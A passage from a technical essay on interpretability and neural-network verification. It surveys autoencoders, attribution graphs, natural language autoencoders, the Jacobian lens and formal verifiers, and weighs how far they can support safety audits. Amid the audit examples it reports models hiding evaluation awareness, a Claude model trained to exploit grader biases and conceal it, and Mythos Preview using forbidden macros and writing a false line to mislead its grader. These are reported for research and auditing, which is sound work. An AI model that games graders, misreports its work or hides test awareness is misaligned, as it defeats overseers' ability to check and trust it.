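Bushnaq therefore prefers to ask how much compute it would take to train an ordinary model to the same loss. The scaling law in DeepMind's 2022 Chinchilla study implies a loss of about 1.93 for a model trained with Chinchilla's compute budget and a good balance of size and training data, and about 2.03 for one trained with a tenth of that budget. If zeroing a layer gave a loss of 13, an autoencoder that raised the loss from 1.93 to 2.03 would score 99% on loss recovered, even though the model would then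 perform only as well as one trained with a tenth of the compute.

The best result Bushnaq knew of was the one-tenth score for GPT-4's autoencoder with 16 million features. He guessed that most other autoencoders would score between a hundredth and a tenth, or worse, but found their published figures hard to convert to this measure. These scores are for an autoencoder in one layer. Tracing a circuit from feature to feature requires autoencoders in several layers, which may lower the score further.

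A good reconstruction score would not be enough either, because the model's own neurons reconstruct its activations perfectly, and researchers were looking for an alternative to neurons. An autoencoder has to be accurate while using only a few features, and those features have to be understandable to people. Some researchers in the same discussion thought autoencoders could be useful despite large reconstruction errors, and recommended judging them by how well they help with practical tasks.

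### How attribution graphs work

An autoencoder lists the features that are active in a layer, but it doesn't show how one feature leads to another. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey et al., 2025) introduced attribution graphs, which trace these connections for one prompt and one output token. These graphs rely on a replacement model, a more readable network that stands in for part of the original.

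In each layer of a transformer, attention heads move information between tokens, and then a block of neurons processes each token separately. The neuron blocks are what the replacement model replaces. Researchers build a graph as follows:

1. They train a network called a cross-layer transcoder. Its features read the activations that enter each neuron block and together predict what the block will output. Each feature can contribute to the output of its own layer and of every later layer. For Claude 3.5 Haiku, Anthropic trained a transcoder with 30 million features.
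2. They substitute the transcoder for all the neuron blocks, which gives the replacement model.
3. They run the original model on the chosen prompt and record where each attention head attends. They fix the replacement model's attention to match, along with the factors that the model uses to rescale its activations. They also measure the transcoder's error at every layer and token and add it back. The replacement model now gives exactly the same output as the original on this prompt.
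4. They calculate how much each feature contributes to each later one. Because the attention is fixed, the total input to feature *t* is a simple sum, Σ *a*ₛ*w*ₛₜ, plus the errors and a few constants. Here *a*ₛ is the strength of an earlier feature *s*, and *w*ₛₜ is the weight of the connection from *s* to *t*.
5. They discard the features and connections that barely affect the output, then group the remaining features by meaning.
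6. They suppress or strengthen groups of features in the original model and check whether its output changes as the graph predicts.

For example, Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". In the graph, features for Dallas activate features for Texas, which combine with features for naming a capital to produce "Austin". When the researchers replaced the Texas features with features for California, the model answered "Sacramento". The graph also contains a weaker direct path from Dallas to Austin, so the model uses both two-step reasoning and a memorised association.

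This example comes from the 2025 study *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, which applies the method to a range of behaviours, including mental arithmetic, medical diagnosis and planning rhymes. The researchers found that their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They chose the prompts and judged the results themselves, so the share could differ on a random sample of Haiku's real work. They wrote that even the successful cases captured only a small part of the model's mechanisms. In an accompanying article, Anthropic estimated that understanding one graph took a few hours, even for prompts of tens of words. The successful graphs are level 3 results, and each covers a single prompt.

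Step 3 also leaves out why a head attended where it did, because the method fixes the attention. A graph can show what information the head moved, but sometimes the main thing to explain is why it attended there. Goel, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *Circuits Updates*, gave Claude 3.5 Haiku 129 two-choice questions, and it answered all of them correctly. When they added a sentence suggesting that the user would do harm with the answer, its accuracy fell to 48.1%. They found that features for detecting harm interacted with a refusal feature and kept attention heads from attending to the correct answer. Weakening the refusal feature alone brought accuracy back up to 93%. This is a clear level 3 result for one behaviour, though the researchers present it as preliminary.

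### Turning activations into sentences

Both features and graphs need an expert to work out what they mean. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, describe a tool whose output is ordinary text. A natural language autoencoder has two parts, both made from copies of the model under study. The first, the verbaliser, receives the activations *h* for one token at one layer and writes a few short paragraphs about them. The second, the reconstructor, reads only those paragraphs and tries to produce the original activations. Training rewards the verbaliser, and adjusts the reconstructor, to reduce the error

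‖*h* − *ĥ*‖²

where *ĥ* is the reconstruction. If the text leaves out something important about *h*, the reconstructor should do worse.

This formula does not require the text to be true, or even readable. In early experiments, some verbalisers came to produce garbled text that the reconstructor could still decode. To prevent this, the researchers first trained both parts on summaries by Claude Opus 4.5, which they had asked to imagine what a model would be thinking about while reading a passage. They acknowledge that this training gives the explanations unknown biases.

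The researchers scored reconstruction by the share of the variation in activations it captured. Always producing the average activation would score 0, and perfect reconstruction would score 1. Scores were 0.3 to 0.4 after the first stage of training, and further training raised them to between 0.6 and 0.8 on three Claude models, the largest of which was Opus 4.6. Paraphrasing the explanations, shuffling their paragraphs or translating them into French lowered the score only slightly, so the explanations probably did not carry the information in a hidden code.

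The explanations also became better at revealing facts that the researchers expected the activations to contain, such as a user's occupation. Some gains were small, such as the rise from 83% to 86% for Opus 4.6 on one classification test.

Many specific statements in the explanations are false. For a text about Korean historical records, the verbaliser's explanation included a source that the text never mentions. Statements about general themes were right more often than statements about details, and statements that recurred over several tokens were more reliable. But the researchers could check only statements about the input text. They cannot calculate an error rate for statements about the model's internal reasoning, which matter most, because nobody has an independent record of that reasoning.

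The researchers therefore tested some explanations by changing them. Given the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it" and asked for a rhyming couplet, Opus 4.6 ended the next line with "rabbit". The explanation at the end of the first line already mentioned a rabbit. The researchers edited it to mention a mouse instead, and cheese instead of carrots. They ran both versions through the reconstructor and added the difference between the results to the model's activations. The model then usually rhymed with "mouse" or "house", but the change succeeded only about half the time, and some of the new lines were odd. The explanation had identified something that affected the output, but not precisely enough to control it.

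### What the explanations found in Opus 4.6

During Anthropic's audit of Opus 4.6 before its release, researchers used the explanations to suggest causes of strange behaviour, then checked those causes with other methods. Early versions of the model sometimes answered English prompts in Russian, Arabic or another language. The explanations mentioned the language well before the model wrote in it, and sometimes before the prompt gave any plausible clue. This led the researchers to suspect faulty training examples in which the prompt had been translated into English but the answer had not. They searched the training data and found such examples.

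In another test, the researchers rigged a calculator tool to return 492 for a problem whose answer was 491. Opus 4.6 reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. The explanations suggested that it had worked out 491 beforehand and relied on that. An attribution graph supported this account, because features for a number ending in 91 outweighed those for the tool's answer.

The audit also looked for evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, because a model that recognises a test may behave better than it would in real use. For each answer, the researchers sampled 50 tokens and had a grader check whether any of the explanations referred to a test. They flagged two ordinary coding sessions (4%), both of which were conversations about designing tests. They flagged more than 5% of the answers on 10 of 16 evaluations, and on 7 of those 10 the model never wrote that it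 suspected a test. The share of flagged answers generally fell when the researchers made the prompts more realistic.

The measure can show that one test is more recognisable than another, but not how often the model suspects a test. In a simulated blackmail scenario, Opus 4.6 wrote that it suspected a test more often than the explanations showed this suspicion. The researchers attribute this partly to the small sample of tokens, but even explanations for tokens right next to the model's statement did not mention a test.

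A separate experiment compared tools for finding a hidden motive. Researchers had trained a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku to exploit supposed biases in the system that scored its answers, such as a preference for recipes that contain chocolate, and to conceal this. An AI auditor with a natural language autoencoder could identify the motive without access to the training data, but sparse autoencoders did not reliably help.

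The result depended on the choice of layer. The output of an autoencoder for a later layer mentioned individual biases but not the motive behind them. The verbaliser also began as a copy of the model being investigated, so it had learned the contents of the same fabricated research paper about the biases. This setup is realistic for a developer auditing its own model, but it makes it harder to tell what came from the activations and what came from the verbaliser's earlier training.

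### The Jacobian lens

The Jacobian lens, described in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Anthropic, 2026), translates activations into single words with a much simpler calculation. Suppose *h* is the list of activations at one layer and token. A small change to *h* alters the final layer's activations for that token and every later one. The Jacobian is the matrix of the rates at which those activations change with *h*. The researchers average it over 1,000 prompts and over token positions to get one matrix *J* for each layer.

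Multiplying *h* by *J* estimates *h*'s usual effect on the final layer. The model's output step then turns this estimate into a score for every token in its vocabulary, and the highest-scoring tokens are those that *h* tends to make the model output, now or later. Averaging separates this general tendency from how the model uses *h* in one particular text.

When the researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to count to five and introspect deeply, it only counted to five. As it counted, the lens showed "halfway" and "done", which appeared in neither the prompt nor the answer, along with words such as "thoughts" and "consciousness". On other inputs, the lens showed that the model had detected a bug in some code and identified suspicious search results as an attempt to manipulate it.

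In safety tests, words such as "leverage", "manipulation" and "panic" appeared in the lens even when the model's answer didn't express them. In one model trained to write malicious code, the lens showed "secretly" and "trick". "Fake" and "fictional" sometimes appeared when a model was taking a test, and removing the matching activations could make the model behave harmfully when it otherwise had not. This is stronger evidence than the words alone because it shows that the activations influenced the model's behaviour.

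The lens does not describe most of the model's features. It finds concepts that correspond to a single token, although the researchers suggest extensions for longer phrases, and its output is mostly noise in the first third of the layers. When the researchers suppressed the part of the model that the lens does describe, the model could still write fluently but struggled with more complex reasoning. The lens may therefore be useful for monitoring deliberate plans but miss much of the automatic processing.

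A set of commentaries by Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues includes an independent replication of some of the method's findings on an open-weight model. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, improved the lens by discarding groups of activations that added noise to the average. Their version more reliably shows the intermediate steps in a model's reasoning. They have also released lenses for open models.

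### Larger models at the same levels

| Method | A large model it reached | Human work | Level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image circuits, 2020 | InceptionV1 (7 million parameters) | Tracing neurons and weights by hand | 3, for a few groups of neurons |
| Indirect-object circuit, 2022 | GPT-2 small (124 million) | Designing interventions by hand | 3, for one task |
| Multiple-choice circuit, 2023 | Chinchilla (70 billion) | Designing interventions by hand | Partly 3, for one task |
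| Sparse autoencoders, 2023 onwards | GPT-4, Claude Mythos Preview | Little, since models can label the features | 1, or 2 in audits |
| Attribution graphs, 2025 | Claude 3.5 Haiku, Opus 4.6 | A few hours per prompt | 3, for about a quarter of prompts tried on Haiku |
| Natural language autoencoders, 2026 | Opus 4.6, Mythos Preview | Reading the text and checking it by other means | 2, with some tests at 3 |
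| Jacobian lens, 2026 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Reading lists of words | 2, with some tests at 3 |

None of these methods has reached level 4 on a large language model. Natural language autoencoders are the easiest to misjudge, because their reconstruction score covers only the contents of one layer. A score of 0.8 therefore doesn't mean that the tool explains most of the model's computation, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues state that it cannot reveal the algorithms that a model runs. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) attempts a more complete account by splitting a model's weights into simpler parts, including the attention layers that earlier methods had struggled with, but so far it has done this only for a small language model.

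### From one token to a long answer

An attribution graph explains one token, while a frontier model's answer can run to thousands of tokens. At two hours per graph, explaining every token in a 1,000-token answer would take 2,000 hours, or about a year of full-time work.

Even a complete set of graphs might not explain the answer, because each graph takes the preceding text as given. If a model misleads the user in its second sentence, the graph for a token in the tenth sentence can show how the model used the earlier falsehood but not why it wrote it. To explain that, someone would have to find the tokens where the decision to mislead formed and connect their graphs. Similarly, a trace of one pass through Hoare's division loop shows how *r* and *q* changed, but the proof depends on an invariant that holds over every pass. Interpretability researchers have no established way to derive a comparable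 statement about a whole answer from graphs of its tokens.

Other methods cover more text but give up detail. A natural language autoencoder writes about 500 tokens for each token it explains, so a transcript of 10,000 tokens would produce 5 million tokens of explanation. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider this roughly the practical limit, and many transcripts in real audits are longer. Sampling reduces the computation but can miss the important passage. Der, Kamath and Thompson (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, propose sparse autoencoders that work with averages over a whole turn of a conversation. An average can describe what a turn was about, but not the order in which things happened.

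### Repeating the work for each new model

When a developer trains a new model, its features and circuits can lie in different places, so most of the analysis has to start again. Astrée also had to be run again for each program, but its developers had already built in the kinds of invariant that the whole family of programs needed, and a run could end in a proof. Training a sparse autoencoder on the new model produces features that someone still has to label and test.

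The amount of repeated work varies widely between methods:

- Sparse autoencoders and transcoders need new training and new labels. Attribution graphs also need new human analysis, because a circuit in one model may not exist in the next.
- A natural language autoencoder needs training for two more language models. For Gemma-3-27B, an open Google model with 27 billion parameters, the main stage took 16 graphics processors a day and a half, or 576 processor-hours, and raised the reconstruction score from 0.38 to 0.71. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues warn that the cost could be prohibitive for frontier models.
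- The Jacobian lens needs only one new matrix per layer, which researchers calculate from about 1,000 prompts.
- Individual neurons need no extra training, as Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, point out.

Some interpretability work carries over between versions of the same model. Anthropic usually trains its natural language autoencoders on a snapshot of a Claude model from early in fine-tuning. The autoencoders also seem to work on the pretrained model and on other versions branching from the snapshot, though Anthropic has not studied this carefully. This is useful during development, when a company may produce many versions of a model. It is still unclear how quickly an explanation goes out of date as training continues. A software developer can list the lines that changed and have Infer check only the affected procedures, but further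 training can change all of a model's weights slightly.

### Interpretability in audits and risk reports

Anthropic now uses several of these methods together before releasing a model. For Claude Mythos Preview, the company trained a sparse autoencoder on a version of the model, at a layer about two-thirds of the way through. *White-Box Interpretability*, an outside summary, lists features for "strategic manipulation" and "avoiding suspicion" among those the autoencoder learned.

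During training, Mythos Preview had to complete a task without using macros, which are stored sequences of commands. It used one anyway and added a line to its program saying that it had not. Anyone who read the program could see the false line, but the natural language autoencoder's explanations also suggested a motive. They described the line as a way to mislead whoever graded the task, although the model had written nothing about misleading anyone.

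Companies also investigate incidents. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, writes that Anthropic's team has worked on several recent cases, including cyberattacks by AI systems on real people and systems, and that the answers often depend on what a model was "thinking" when it acted. The team has moved much of its effort to such immediate uses, as Google DeepMind's team did in 2025 (*A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*). One reason is that models increasingly solve problems without writing out their reasoning. Claude Mythos 5.2 does this much better than earlier Claude models, so its written reasoning reveals less.

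Anthropic's formal risk assessments combine interpretability with many other kinds of evidence. In April 2026, Anthropic judged the overall risk from Mythos Preview to be very low, but higher than for earlier models. Its *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, bases its argument about misalignment on eight claims. One is that the models are very unlikely to have severe, pervasive misalignment that nobody has noticed. Anthropic supports this claim with its experience of earlier models, experiments with deliberately adversarial training, an analysis of these models' training, and an alignment assessment, which includes findings like those from the Opus 4.6 audit. Other claims concern what a model could do covertly and whether safeguards such as monitoring would prevent a catastrophe.

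The August report lists undetected evaluation awareness among its limitations. Natural language autoencoders can help, since they detected awareness that Opus 4.6 never expressed, but they cannot yet show how much remains undetected. A tool with unknown gaps is much better at showing that a problem exists than at providing evidence that it is absent, which a risk assessment needs.

In the August report, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk from misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low". According to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026), the company based this change on recent cybersecurity incidents, which are evidence from models' behavior.

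## How an explanation of a model can be checked

A proof assistant checks whether a proof establishes a theorem, which refers to a specification that people have written. Interpretability needs two separate comparisons. The first is between an explanation and the model, whose computation serves as an exact and complete specification, but there are far too many inputs to compare the two on all of them. The second is between the model and what people want from it. For most of what a language model does, nobody has written that down in a form a machine could check.

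### Removing and swapping components

Researchers usually test an explanation with interventions like those they use to find circuits. To remove a component, or everything outside a proposed circuit, they have to set its activations to some other value. If they choose zero, the model may never produce that value itself, so any damage could come from the unusual value instead of the missing component. Averages and values from other inputs are less artificial.

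A circuit that reproduces the behaviour by itself can still be the wrong explanation, as Drori's circuits for a nonsense task showed. A component may also have been in use even if removing it has no effect, because another component may have taken over its function.

Causal scrubbing, which Lawrence Chan and colleagues proposed in 2022, tests a more detailed hypothesis. Suppose the hypothesis is that a neuron records only whether quoted text opened with a single or a double mark. Researchers should then be able to replace the neuron's value with its value from any other text that opened with the same mark, without changing the prediction. They make many swaps that the hypothesis permits, randomise the parts that should be irrelevant, and measure how much the model's performance drops. A large drop means the hypothesis is wrong or incomplete. A small drop is weaker evidence, because a vague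 hypothesis permits few swaps and errors inside the network can cancel out before they reach the output.

Researchers can also test an interpretability method on a model whose workings they already know. Tracr, a tool from 2023, converts program code into a transformer, and Anthropic trained a hidden motive into Claude 3.5 Haiku. These models provide a known answer, much as Astrée's developers had a program in which nearly every alarm was false. A method that misses the known answer is unreliable, but one that finds it may still miss behaviour that arose unintentionally, since deliberate training could leave clearer traces.

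### Comparing every step

Palumbo, Mangal and colleagues (2025), in *Validating Mechanistic Interpretations*, object that causal scrubbing and similar methods mostly judge an explanation by its effect on the output. They borrow the two maps of abstract interpretation to compare the intermediate steps as well. Here α translates the network's activations into the symbols that the explanation uses, and γ translates symbols back into activations. An explanation must meet four conditions, each with probability at least 1 − ε on inputs from a chosen distribution:

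- Running the network up to any step and applying α gives the same symbols as running the explanation up to that step.
- The same holds for each step alone, starting from the network's own activations.
- Replacing all the network's steps up to any point with the explanation's steps, and applying γ, leaves the output unchanged.
- The same holds when only one step is replaced.

Checking each step of an explanation separately is not enough. If each of 100 steps is wrong on a different 1% of inputs, every step passes with an error tolerance of ε = 0.01, yet the explanation has a wrong step on every input.

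Palumbo and colleagues tried the conditions on a two-layer transformer that decides whether small logical formulas have a solution. The first layer gathers the clauses of the formula. In the second, 34 neurons each respond to formulas that particular assignments of true and false would satisfy. The researchers compared two explanations of the second layer, one simple and one using decision trees. The simple explanation gave a different final answer from the model on at most 0.3% of formulas, compared with 1.3% for the decision trees. But it was wrong about which neurons were active on up to 31% of formulas, compared with 18%. Someone who tested only the outputs would have chosen the simple explanation, even though it described the neurons less accurately.

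The well-known explanation of the modular-addition network also passed, but the result depended on what counted as a match. The researchers treated intermediate values as equal if they had the same effect on everything that followed. When they instead compared the values rounded to one decimal place, the second step never matched.

These are statistical results. For the first layer of the formula network, the explanation matched on all of the roughly 80,000 test formulas. When *n* random tests produce no failures, the true failure rate is below about 3/*n* with 95% confidence, which here is about 1 in 27,000. Ruling out a failure that occurs once in a billion inputs, at the same confidence, would take about 3 billion tests without a mismatch. Even that many tests would not cover an attacker who deliberately chooses unusual inputs.

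### Passing bounds through a network

Neural network verification tries to prove that no input in a set *X* leads to an output in a set *S* of unsafe outputs. Such a proof covers every input in *X*, including those an attacker might choose. For an image classifier, *X* might contain every version of one photograph in which no pixel has changed by more than a small amount, and *S* might contain every output with the wrong label.

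Most verifiers pass bounds from layer to layer, as Astrée passes them from one instruction to the next. Take a neuron that computes

*z* = 2*x*₁ − 3*x*₂

and outputs max(0, *z*), a common design called ReLU. Let *x*₁ lie between 1 and 2, and *x*₂ between 0 and 1. The smallest possible *z* is 2 − 3 = −1 and the largest is 4 − 0 = 4, so the output lies between 0 and 4.

In many networks, a layer's input also bypasses the layer and joins its output. Suppose the next layer computes max(0, *z*) − *z*. Interval arithmetic treats the two terms as unrelated and gives a range from −4 to 5. Verifiers do better by enclosing the neuron between two parallel lines:

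0.8*z* ≤ max(0, *z*) ≤ 0.8*z* + 0.8

This keeps track of how the output depends on *z*. Subtracting *z* then gives a value between −0.2*z* and −0.2*z* + 0.8, which always lies between −0.8 and 1. The verifier can also split the problem into two cases. If *z* is at least 0, the result is exactly 0. If *z* is negative, the result is −*z*, which is at most 1. The exact range is therefore 0 to 1. But each neuron whose input could be on either side of zero can double the number of cases, so *n* such neurons can produce 2*ⁿ* cases. The best verifiers run on graphics processors and combine line bounds with splitting on only some neurons.

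### From Reluplex to the 2026 competition

Reluplex, published in 2017, extended an SMT solver to neural networks with ReLU activations. Its test case was ACAS Xu, a set of 45 networks that advise aircraft how to avoid collisions. Each has 300 neurons and about 13,000 parameters. Checking one property took between seconds and days, and some checks never finished.

*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) gives verifiers just under two minutes for each of the same properties. The largest network in the competition is now VGG16, an image classifier with 138 million parameters, about 10,000 times as many as an ACAS Xu network. The winning tool, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. The runner-up, Vibecheck, which its developers built in two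 months with Claude Code, solved 56 fewer.

Parameter counts make the progress look greater than it is. Some of the VGG16 problems allow only one pixel to vary. Transformers, the design behind language models, are hard to verify, so one set of problems uses two small image classifiers of this type, with at most 76,000 parameters and three layers. The difficulty also depends on the type of network and how it was trained. In a separate trial on six image classifiers trained to be robust, α,β-CROWN had 1,000 seconds per problem and ran out of time on 5% of 60,000 problems. For one of the networks, it ran out of time on 14%.

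The verifiers are also less trustworthy than Lean's small proof checker. Eight of the 13 tools, including the winner, gave at least one answer that the organisers counted as incorrect or that lacked a valid counterexample. The competition includes some problems with known answers or hidden counterexamples to catch such faults. Ladner and colleagues hope eventually to require each tool to produce a proof that another program can check.

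A successful verifier run is a level 5 result about a narrow property, and it needs no explanation of the network. Verifiers can also check explanations. In *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026) place a vision network and a proposed circuit side by side, feed both the same input, and use α,β-CROWN to bound the difference between their outputs over a whole region of inputs. In a similar test, they hold the inputs to the circuit fixed and let the activations outside it take every value they could have across a region. Circuits that researchers had found by testing sampled inputs could fail after even tiny changes.

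Hadad and colleagues also show that a circuit can be larger than necessary even if removing any single component breaks it. Suppose a model outputs *x*₂, and a circuit uses exclusive or to combine three components that compute *x*₂, *x*₁ and *x*₁. Removing any one component makes the output wrong, but the two copies of *x*₁ cancel, so removing both leaves a correct circuit of one component. Ruling out every such reduction takes many more calls to the verifier than testing components one at a time.

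### Explanations that shorten a proof

An explanation of a model can also reduce the computation needed to prove a guarantee about it. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, trained 151 one-layer transformers to pick the largest of four whole numbers from 0 to 63. The most direct way to prove a model's accuracy is to run it on every possible sequence, which means 64⁴ (about 17 million) runs for four numbers and more than a billion for five.

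Gross and colleagues found that the models give a number about 3.4 times as much attention as the next smaller one, and then copy the number they attend to. Because attention produces a weighted average, they could prove that a model is right on a complicated sequence if it is right on certain simpler ones with at most three distinct numbers. Shorter proofs use more of the explanation, such as the fact that attention depends on a number's size and hardly on its position.

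| Proof | Approximate operations | Average accuracy proved |
|---|---|---|
| Run every sequence | 140 trillion | 99.9% |
| Check simpler sequences | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Use most of the explanation | 2 million | 70.2% |
| Simplify one part too crudely | 2 million | 0.0003% |

The bound falls because a proof must assume that whatever the explanation leaves out takes the values that hurt accuracy most, whereas an ordinary experiment gives those parts typical values. A more faithful explanation limits how much the unexplained parts can lower accuracy, so it gives a higher bound for a proof of the same length. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) therefore recommends grading explanations with compact proofs, using the bound to measure accuracy and the proof's length to measure simplicity.

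Such proofs are hard to extend to larger models because small unexplained errors build up. If 100 independent errors are each of size 1, their sum is typically about 10, but a proof that doesn't account for how they combine must allow for 100. Gross and colleagues had this problem even with a one-layer model. When they approximated several matrices separately, the worst-case error was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, which made the bound useless. They suspect that there is often no short explanation for why such errors don't accumulate, and suggest settling for arguments about typical errors instead of worst cases.

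### Replacement models under paraphrase

Ladner and Althoff (2026), in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, applied verification to sparse autoencoders and transcoders, the substitute networks that researchers use to read most features of language models. They first tested whether the features stay the same when a sentence is reworded, using five open models with 124 million to 2.6 billion parameters. They used three strengths of paraphrase: replacing one word with a synonym, replacing all the content words before a target word, and having a language model rephrase the sentence.

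For each sentence, they recorded the model's activations at the target word under every paraphrase and took the smallest box containing them, which gives each activation a range. They then searched the box for the point that changed the 20 strongest features most. The table shows the overlap between the two lists of features, averaged across layers. Overlap is the number of features on both lists divided by the number on at least one.

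| Model and stand-in | One synonym | All content words | Rephrased |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, autoencoder | 0.37 | 0.18 | 0.13 |
| GPT-2, transcoder | 0.79 | 0.62 | 0.54 |
| Gemma 2 2B, autoencoder | 0.78 | 0.59 | 0.54 |
| Gemma 2 2B, transcoder | 0.57 | 0.33 | 0.31 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, autoencoder | 0.66 | 0.45 | 0.42 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen 1.5B, autoencoder | 0.49 | 0.29 | 0.20 |

An overlap of 0.37 corresponds to about 11 shared features out of 20, and 0.13 to about 5. In one example, the target word in a request about growing a laboratory sample was "culture", and four of the eight strongest features concerned biology. The search found a point where all four dropped out of the top eight after a change as slight as "someone" to "somebody". An auditor who relied on those features might have let the request through.

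These figures probably overstate the danger from real paraphrases, because the box allows every combination of values within the recorded ranges, including combinations that may not come from any sentence. The search shows that the features can change this much inside the box, but it doesn't find a sentence that causes such a change.

Ladner and Althoff then measured faithfulness directly. For each layer, a verifier bounded δ, the largest difference between any activation and its reconstruction over the whole box. (For transcoders, it compared the outputs of the transcoder and the neuron block.) For the GPT-2 autoencoder at layer 1, δ was typically below 1, about as much as the activations changed under paraphrase. Later layers were much worse, and the verifier's imprecision was only part of the reason, since direct searches also found larger errors there. Each check took about a minute and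 a half on a laptop.

Next they retrained GPT-2's layer 6 autoencoder to keep the error small throughout each box. The certified bound fell by about 90% and the average number of active features fell from 74 to 14, but accuracy on ordinary text dropped slightly. With boxes of one fixed size for all sentences, the bound fell by 40% to 71% for the three larger sizes but nearly tripled for the smallest. Even the improved bound was loose. Half of the boxes allowed activations to move by less than 0.7 from the centre, while the median certified error was about 50.

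Only 2 or 3 of the 20 strongest features were certain to stay in the top 20 after retraining. The verifier calculates a range for the strength of each feature, and a feature passes only if fewer than 20 others could reach the bottom of its range. If a feature's strength could fall to 3 and 20 others could rise to 3, it fails, even if these changes could never all happen at once. The true number of stable features may therefore be higher.

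Ladner and Althoff attribute the low number mainly to GPT-2 itself, which changed its next-word prediction for 21% of the paraphrases that replaced one word with a synonym. A faithful stand-in for a fragile model should have features that change too. Stable features alone don't show that an autoencoder is good, since one that always produced the same harmless features would have a perfect overlap.

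The verifier also produced bounds, though less precise ones, for the larger models, including an autoencoder with 131,072 features for Llama 3.2 1B. Each guarantee covers one layer at a time, for inputs inside a box built from sampled paraphrases. Verifying the whole model would require proving that every output of one block of layers falls inside the box for the next. At layer 6 of GPT-2, the boxes were still about five times too small for this. Even a faithful autoencoder might lack a feature for the unsafe concept an auditor is looking for.

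### Extracting a program

Another option is to turn the network into ordinary code and verify the code. *Opening the AI black box* (Michaud, Liao and colleagues, 2024) presents MIPS, a tool that automatically converts small recurrent networks, which read a list one item at a time and carry an internal state forward. MIPS trains the smallest network it can find for a task, simplifies the weights, and looks for clusters in the internal states that could stand for bits or whole numbers. It then searches for short formulas that reproduce the changes between states and writes them as a Python program.

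For a network that adds binary numbers, the core of the program was:

```
next_a = b ^ c ^ d
next_b = b+c+d > 1
```

Here `c` and `d` are the next two digits, `b` is the carry, and `^` means exclusive or. This is the method children learn for adding in columns. The researchers proved by hand, using the verification tool Dafny, that the program adds any two binary numbers correctly.

MIPS solved 32 of 62 tasks. It failed when the internal states were too noisy to form clean clusters or when the network computed with continuous quantities, as it did when finding the most common number in a list. The proof also covers only the program, so the network might still differ from it on an untested input, just as a C program can differ from its Lean model. The simplest remedy is to use the program instead of the network, but nobody has extracted a program from a large language model that does everything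 the model does.

### The missing specification

The properties in these studies are easy to state, such as whether a photograph keeps its label, whether the output is the largest of four numbers, or whether a program adds correctly. One set of problems in the verification competition has a less exact goal. A small network must recognise when a user asks whether a chatbot is a machine, so that the chatbot can admit that it is. The specification is a set of boxes in a 30-dimensional space, each drawn around rewordings of one known question. The verifier can prove that the network recognises everything in a box, but a new way of asking may fall outside every box.

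Deception is even harder, because whether a statement deceives depends on what the model represents as true and what the listener will conclude. An auditor could replace the informal goal with a condition on the model's internals, such as a feature labelled "deception" staying below some strength. A verifier could then check that condition for a stated set of inputs, but the guarantee would be only as reliable as the label, and features with reassuring labels can appear or vanish within Ladner and Althoff's boxes. Safety goals written in terms of features therefore require solving the faithfulness problem first.

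### What can be checked at each size

| Kind of check | Largest model discussed | Level it can support |
|---|---|---|
| Swapping components or features | Commercial models such as Claude Opus 4.6 | 3, for chosen prompts |
| Comparing every step | Transformers with one or two layers | 4, on typical inputs |
| Compact proofs | One-layer transformers | 5, for accuracy on a toy task |
| Certified error of a stand-in | Gemma 2 2B (2.6 billion parameters) | 5, for one layer at a time |
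| Verifying a network's outputs | VGG16 (138 million parameters) | 5, for small changes to one input |

Only level 3 explanations can be checked on frontier models today, and those checks are experiments on a limited number of inputs. Verification is moving towards language models, and in 2026 the developers of NeuralSAT, one of the competing tools, published a method aimed at large GPT models. But larger verifiers alone would not bring interpretability to level 4, because a verifier can prove that an image keeps its label without showing how the network recognises it. Checks that cover a whole explanation have worked only where researchers already understood nearly everything the network does.

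## Whether neural networks divide into parts that can be studied separately

Analysers for large programs usually study one part at a time. They rely on narrow interfaces, meaning that each part affects the others only in a few known ways. Infer can summarise a procedure briefly because callers depend only on what the procedure requires and does. Programmers created those interfaces, largely so that people could work on one part without reading the rest, but nobody designs such interfaces for the features and circuits inside a neural network.

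### How the work grows when parts interact

Suppose a system has 1,000 parts. If each part interacts with five others, an analyst must describe 1,000 parts and check 2,500 connections, and both numbers double when the system doubles in size. If any part can affect any other, there are 499,500 pairs to check, and doubling the system roughly quadruples that number. In the worst case, every combination of parts matters, and there are 2¹⁰⁰⁰ combinations.

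How much cheap AI labour could help depends on whether a network's parts can be studied separately. If they can, 100 times as much labour would cover 100 times as many parts. If every pair of parts needed checking, it would cover only 10 times as many, and if every combination needed checking, it would cover only six or seven more parts.

A transformer's parts can interact freely. For each token, the model keeps a running list of activations called the residual stream. Attention heads and neurons in every layer read from it and add their results to it, so a neuron in an early layer can influence any neuron in a later one. Global variables similarly let distant parts of a program affect each other. Astrée's developers faced this problem in flight-control code and overcame it because they could work out which kinds of invariant such programs need.

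Training doesn't separate a neural network into independent parts. It adjusts all the weights together to reduce prediction error, and making the parts independent doesn't in itself reduce that error.

### Five features in two neurons

Superposition would make the parts even harder to separate. Suppose a network has to represent five features, A to E, with only two neurons. It can give each feature a direction, spaced evenly like the corners of a pentagon:

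| Active feature | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| B | 0.31 | 0.95 |
| C | −0.81 | 0.59 |
| D | −0.81 | −0.59 |
| E | 0.31 | −0.95 |

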